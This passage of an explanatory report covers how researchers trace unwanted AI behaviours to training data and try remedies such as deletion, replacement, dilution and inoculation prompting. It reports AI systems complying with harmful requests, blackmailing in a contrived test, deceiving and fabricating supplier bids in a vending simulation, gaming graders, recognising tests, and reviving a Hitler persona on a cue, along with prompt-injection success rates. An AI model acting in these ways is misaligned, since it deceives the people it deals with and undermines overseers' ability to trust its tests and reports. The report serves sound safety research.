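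A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula is strictly valid only for very small changes in a row's weight, but auditors usually want to delete thousands of rows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies have found that influence estimates only weakly match the actual effects of such changes in language models.

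Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tried a simpler approach in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After DPO, OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Without the instruction, it still refused. To find the cause, they used the model from before DPO to calculate two kinds of vector:

- For the behaviour, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful response. They averaged the result over 150 prompts to make a probe.
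- For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one.

They ranked the 378,000 pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with the probe, then repeated DPO with changes to the data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels of those pairs instead reduced it by 78 per cent, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84 per cent.

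The probe outperformed an influence-based method and an LLM judge when the team removed many pairs, but did worse than both when the team removed the fewest. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the influence-based method and $500 for the judge.

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a request for crude or explicit comic fiction and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that such pairs are systematically mislabelled, but one of the prompts only asked for a poem mocking a public figure, which many people would accept. The dataset also contained similar pairs in which the refusal was chosen. What the model learned therefore depended partly on the balance between the two kinds of pair, which nobody could judge from a single pair.

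This probe requires a model that has already learned the behaviour, so it can explain a problem but not predict it. The team also grouped test prompts and training pairs by vector similarity, without specifying a behaviour, and found groups related to harmful compliance. They don't claim that this would have led them to the formatting trigger.

### Attributing behaviour to concepts

Ordinary influence functions often measure a behaviour by the model's loss on one test response. That response contains many irrelevant details, so training rows may rank highest merely because they share its vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the behaviour φ by the strength of a concept, v · a, where the vector v can be a persona vector or an SAE feature.

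They also show how the influence formula relates to persona vectors. If one ignores the Hessian and the differences in how each input depends on the parameters, the formula reduces to an expression roughly proportional to the projection difference, so the screening method is a crude estimate of influence. A simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response and uses only v · a(x, y).

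The two shortcuts, projection difference and the vector filter, are much faster than Concept Influence. For 1,000 rows, they took 142 and 57 seconds respectively, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian.

The team tested the methods on four datasets in which half the rows were faulty, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They removed the highest-ranked rows, retrained the model and had an LLM judge score how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well when the faulty rows resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes. A careful reader could have rejected each faulty row individually, so these results don't show how well any of the methods would find a flaw that exists only in aggregate.

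The vector filter, which needs the least compute of these methods, had its best result on real conversations from the OpenAssistant collection. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of rows that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, though this safety gain is small in absolute terms.

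Kowal and colleagues also used SAE features to group the training rows, then added up the influence of the rows in each group. For a test response that described how to take violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which were more closely related to the harmful behaviour. Removing whole groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the model more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

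Grouping makes attribution more useful for aggregate flaws, but only if the responsible rows share a recognisable concept. For example, removing the highest-ranked preference pairs did not reduce Olmo 3's sycophancy. If nearly every row contributes a little, even an accurate ranking won't identify a small set of rows to remove.

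## Removing, rebalancing and reviewing alignment data

In 2026, two teams tried to remove unwanted behaviours by deleting the rows of ordinary SFT data that an attribution method had ranked as most responsible for them, then retraining. This worked much less well than they had expected.

### Deleting the rows that seem responsible

Researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety, reported the more direct test in July 2026. They fine-tuned the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on about 25,000 rows, a 1 per cent sample of its SFT data. They then picked behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold type and refusing requests.

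The team scored every row for its contribution to each behaviour, using four kinds of attribution:

- influence functions
- a probe trained to separate responses that strongly show the behaviour from responses that strongly avoid it
- the change in a row's activations between the two models, compared with the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour
- an LLM judge, told to ignore the topic and look for habits that could encourage the behaviour indirectly

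They removed the top 10 per cent of rows, and in other runs the top 25 per cent, then retrained the model. As a control, they removed the same number of rows at random. Targeted deletion was generally no better than random deletion, except for refusal.

The methods did work when the team planted a flaw by mixing 6,000 rows of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed 6,000 rows, and the team measured misalignment on eight standard questions.

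| Method of choosing rows | Planted rows removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9 |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2 |
| Activation change | 4,058 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7 |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0 |

This rules out a simple bug as the cause of the failure on real data. But a reader could identify and reject reckless financial advice by checking each row on its own, so the planted test provides little evidence about flaws that exist only in aggregate.

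The team has two explanations for the main result. The signal may be spread so thinly over the data that no quarter of the rows holds much more than its share. Alternatively, the model may have learned the behaviours before SFT, and almost any training that turns it into an assistant may bring them out. OLMo 3's mid-training data already included Tülu 3's SFT set, which is also a source of OLMo 3's SFT data.

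Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. Many of the behaviours appeared even when the team trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. When the team cut off responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them, the model usually produced the behaviour too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which SFT seems to have taught. Refusal was also the only behaviour that deletion could reduce, and adding the rows ranked highest for it to the coding data brought it back. Validating feelings fits the explanation less well, because deletion failed to reduce it even though SFT seems to have taught it.

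The team stripped the bold markers from the training data, but the model used bold type as often as before, even though this should have been the easiest habit to remove. A reader disputes this result after attempting a quick replication, which the reader described as rough. The reader understood the team to have edited only the coding data, and found that removing bold type from the right rows did reduce its use. The team had also reported bold type in 29 per cent of responses before SFT and 96 per cent after, but the reader, using different questions, measured 69 per cent before. Until someone repeats the experiment carefully, the bold-type result is weak support for either explanation.

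Deleting data has worked better for removing knowledge than for changing how a model answers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data builds safeguards that resist tampering. A fact that appears in few documents is easier to remove than a way of answering that appears in most of them.

### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario.

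The team trained the pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, varying only which model generated the responses. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They largely went away with OLMo's own training responses, which came from two other companies' models, and with responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, so pretraining alone can't explain these two traits. Distress fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model generated the responses.

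The team then compared deletion with replacement. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two available responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with OLMo's removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The team saw the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each of the 734 responses pushes the model towards a trait by 3 units and each of the other 9,266 pushes it by 0.2, for a total of about 4,055. Deleting the 734 leaves about 1,853, which may still be enough to teach the trait. Replacing them with responses that push by 3 units in the opposite direction brings the total to about −349, because the replacements also offset the push from the other 9,266.

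The date result is clearer than the blackmail result. Nearly every replacement the team tried affected blackmail, including one that covered only 89 prompts about refusals, so role-play may not be the specific cause. Replacement also requires a writer without the trait, and that writer will have other habits.

### What Anthropic dropped from Claude Opus 4.8

In the best-known production case, Anthropic left a whole component of training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and that Anthropic found this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour.

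Opus 4.8 was more honest. It never misreported flawed results in one test, and its rate of overconfidence in another was a tenth of Opus 4.7's. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, earlier Claude models had deceived people to make more money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the benchmark's maker, Andon Labs, found that the new model still joined price cartels, though less than before, and described it as better aligned but worse at the task.

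The table compares the two models. The last four rows show how often prompt injections succeeded with extended thinking on and Anthropic's additional safeguards off. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads during a task.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Vending-Bench 2 balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
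| Tool use, within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Web browsing, share of attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic attributes the lower balances to the model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating, but doesn't say why prompt injections succeeded more often. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside commentary, judged that removing the training was the likely reason. That is plausible, but resistance to prompt injection didn't fall in every setting. Attackers given 200 attempts at the coding tasks did about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better during web browsing, though that comparison is unfair to Opus 4.7 because the testers had developed the attacks against it.

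Anthropic hasn't released the examples or the experiment that linked them to dishonesty. The two models also differ in other ways, so the removal may not explain all of the gain in honesty. Ye and colleagues call the component a dataset, but Anthropic writes only of "training" and "training environments", which could mean reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each example looked acceptable on its own, as it would have to if the flaw existed only in aggregate, or whether some examples openly rewarded underhanded behavior.

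Later models also did worse on this test of honesty. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back towards the earlier ones. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while fabricating bids from suppliers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether these models received similar training. A developer that drops a training component usually still wants the skill it taught, so it will need data that teaches hard bargaining without lying.

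### Diluting a flaw can hide it

Another common remedy is to add good data until the bad data makes up only a small share. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this with recipes in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In their dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. After training on a set with 20 per cent fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

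The arithmetic explains why adding safe recipes did not solve the problem. If k fish recipes are poisonous and m other recipes are safe, the poisonous share of the whole set is

k / (k + m),

which falls as m grows. But the share of fish recipes that are poisonous stays at 100 per cent. To lower it, a developer would have to add safe fish recipes. A counterexample needs to have the same cue as the rows it is meant to counter. The retraining experiment on Tülu 3's invention questions met this condition, because the added questions about real inventions had the same form as those about false ones.

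The same team mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With a system prompt requiring answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code, so reducing that share could make those answers worse.

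Later training on good data helped more. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate with the coding prompt was down to 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

A reader could reject some rows in these datasets individually, but the result matters for aggregate flaws because it concerns how models separate one kind of context from another. It also casts some doubt on the perfect score in the MATS team's planted test, where the judge left 163 rows of reckless advice in a set of 6,000. The eight standard questions might not reveal what the model would tell someone asking about investments.

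### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the responses unchanged and adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it on mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 was trained on these answers with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When the prompt was removed, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

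Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The gradient of the loss illustrates this. If a model gives Spanish the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), then

d(−ln p)/dz = −(1 − p).

Without the instruction, p might be 0.01, and each row pushes z up with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.95, the strength falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much.

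This makes the method attractive for aggregate flaws, because nobody has to identify the responsible rows. In one test, Tan and colleagues used training data that contained only odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. No row was harmful, but the trained model became somewhat misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training rows substantially reduced this. But the instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour, so a developer still needs a reasonable idea of what is wrong. A similar instruction that didn't mention the behaviour failed.

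The instruction also has to bring out the trait in the model before training. Another team's *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) predicted how much the method would suppress a trait from how strongly the prompt brings it out. In one test, the trained model lost almost all of an unwanted brevity while keeping almost all of a desired playfulness. In other cases the method overshot or had the opposite effect.

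*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence from production, in a 2025 report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent when reinforcement learning had taught a model to cheat on its tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduces the benefit with Llama 3.3 70B but mentions another replication that found no benefit.

The main weakness is that the trait can return in response to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues applied the method to the biographical data that leads a model to say it is Hitler. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never said this, whereas ordinarily trained models did so 31 per cent of the time. When given the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the inoculated models did so close to 100 per cent of the time. They also claimed to be Hitler in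 a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters. One of ten training runs failed to suppress the persona at all. A different instruction worked much better, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

Riché and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing the instruction with a small set of trained parameters. They train these parameters to produce the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns from the flawed data, and then remove them. The method left fewer hidden triggers and also worked for traits that a prompt can't elicit. Its simplest version lost more of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and the average advantage across nine tests is uncertain.

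Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could supply the framing in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting cheating on tests as a useful way to find weaknesses, then rewarded it for cheating on 103 coding problems. When questioned, the model gave answers that agreed with the documents. But it became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents. A model's answers about its training are therefore poor evidence of how that training will generalise.

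### Matching the remedy to the flaw

The best-supported remedy depends on the kind of flaw. The last column gives results from experiments that trained a model after changing the data or its framing.

| Flaw | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed proportion | Add rows on the neglected side | Documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9% |
| Repeated structure | Delete copies or vary the wording | Deduplication cut verbatim copying about tenfold; moving a stock refusal to the end reduced needless refusals |
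| Cue tied to a behaviour | Add counterexamples with the same cue | Questions about real inventions reduced false denials |
| Joint implication | Drop the chunk or reframe it | Reframing suppressed the Hitler persona, but certain prompts revived it |
| Faint tilt | Have another model write the responses | Replacing 7% of responses removed date confusion; deleting those prompts did not |
| Missing cases | Write the missing cases | Adding tools and varied system prompts together reduced misalignment |

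The evidence for counterexamples is the most convincing because Murray and colleagues tested them separately from other changes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues got a similar result with preference pairs. The evidence for adding missing cases is weaker because Anthropic changed two things at once.

Classing date confusion as a faint tilt is a judgement, because nobody has identified what in the remaining responses teaches it. The row for joint implication has the weakest support. Deleting individual training examples makes little sense when each is harmless, and adding contrasting examples can strengthen a persona, as it did for the user called Michael. Dropping the whole chunk should work if nothing else in the mix implies the same thing, but the model also loses whatever else the chunk taught.

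A developer can't assume that halving the share of bad data will halve its effect. In the privacy experiments, most of the harm to GPT-4o mini remained even when the data was evenly balanced.

### A review procedure for safety data

These results suggest a procedure for reviewing data before it goes into a safety-training mix. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, although each step has some experimental support. It could be applied, for example, to a chunk of 5,000 rows that trains a model to warn people about dangerous combinations of medicines.

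1. **Write down where the behaviour should stop.** The model should warn someone who plans to take two drugs that interact, but not someone who asks how to spell a drug's name. Without such a statement, a reviewer can't tell a useful correlation from a flaw.
2. **Include contrasting cases.** For each type of warning, add prompts of similar length, tone and format that need no warning. They should differ from the original only in what ought to decide the answer. Vary the wording of the warnings too.
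3. **Audit the combined mix.** Suppose that 4,500 of the chunk's responses contain a warning, and that the rest of the mix has 500 prompts about medicines, ten of them with warnings. In the combined data, 82 per cent of questions about medicines get one. If only a third of real users' questions call for a warning, the mix needs more ordinary answers, even if each chunk serves its own purpose well.
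4. **Train a small pilot and test it broadly.** Compare models trained with the chunk to models trained with the same number of rows from elsewhere in the mix, using several runs of each. Test behaviours unrelated to medicine, and repeat the tests with the chunk's own format and vocabulary in the prompt.
5. **Record the results.** Keep the stated boundary, the counts by chunk, the name of the model that wrote the responses and the outcome of every pilot, including those that found nothing.

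The last step is easy to neglect, but it may be the lowest-effort way to improve later reviews. In Chen and colleagues' forecasting test, the past frequency of each failure predicted side effects better than frontier models did after reading the data.

Reinforcement learning needs a different version of the third step, because the model writes its own responses during training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training. Another model summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was, and researchers read the results. They found that in about 0.1 per cent of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. A person reading 200 random transcripts would have had an 18 per cent chance of seeing even one such episode.

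### What a review costs

Retraining took the MATS team more time and money than attribution did. Suppose that for each of the 20 chunks in a mix, a developer trains three pilots without that chunk, then trains three more on the full mix, for a total of 63 runs. If each pilot costs 1 per cent as much as the full SFT run, together they cost 63 per cent as much. That adds a lot to the cost of SFT but is small compared with the cost of pretraining.

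Small pilot runs miss some problems. A 1 per cent sample of Tülu 3 would contain about two of the 220 prompts that concern the model's maker, so a developer has to keep small, suspicious groups whole, which exaggerates their influence. The MATS team's pilot model behaved like an assistant in only 49 per cent of responses, compared with 98 per cent for the released model. Side effects often transfer between models, but surprising ones transfer less reliably, and finding no problem in a small model is weaker evidence than finding one.

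It makes sense to put the most effort into the data that shapes behaviour most. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. It warns that this may not hold for other models. Olmo 3 is a counterexample, since it acquired sycophancy during DPO.

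### Whether testing the finished model is enough

A developer could reasonably skip this work on the data and test the finished model instead. Users interact only with the model, and many correlations in a training set never cause harm. Auditors also raise false alarms, while a failed test shows a real problem. Testing is necessary in any case, since no audit of the data can predict every effect.

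A test can find a conditional flaw only if it includes the right condition. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and asking more of them would not have helped. An auditor who had looked at the recipes would have known to ask about fish. Detecting rare effects also takes many samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least once a behaviour that occurs in 0.41 per cent of responses, a tester needs about 730 responses under the right condition.

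Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could, when asked, tell real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy. The model's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test, so test results still have some value. But the model's ability to recognise tests makes those results less certain for rare, high-stakes behaviour, which developers can seldom observe in ordinary use.

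Flaws in training data are easier to fix before training, when a developer may only need to rewrite a few hundred responses. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblins, and Anthropic did not remove the business training until the next model. Once a model is trained, the developer has to retrain it, add more training that may only hide the flaw, or release it with an instruction against the behavior, such as not to mention goblins.
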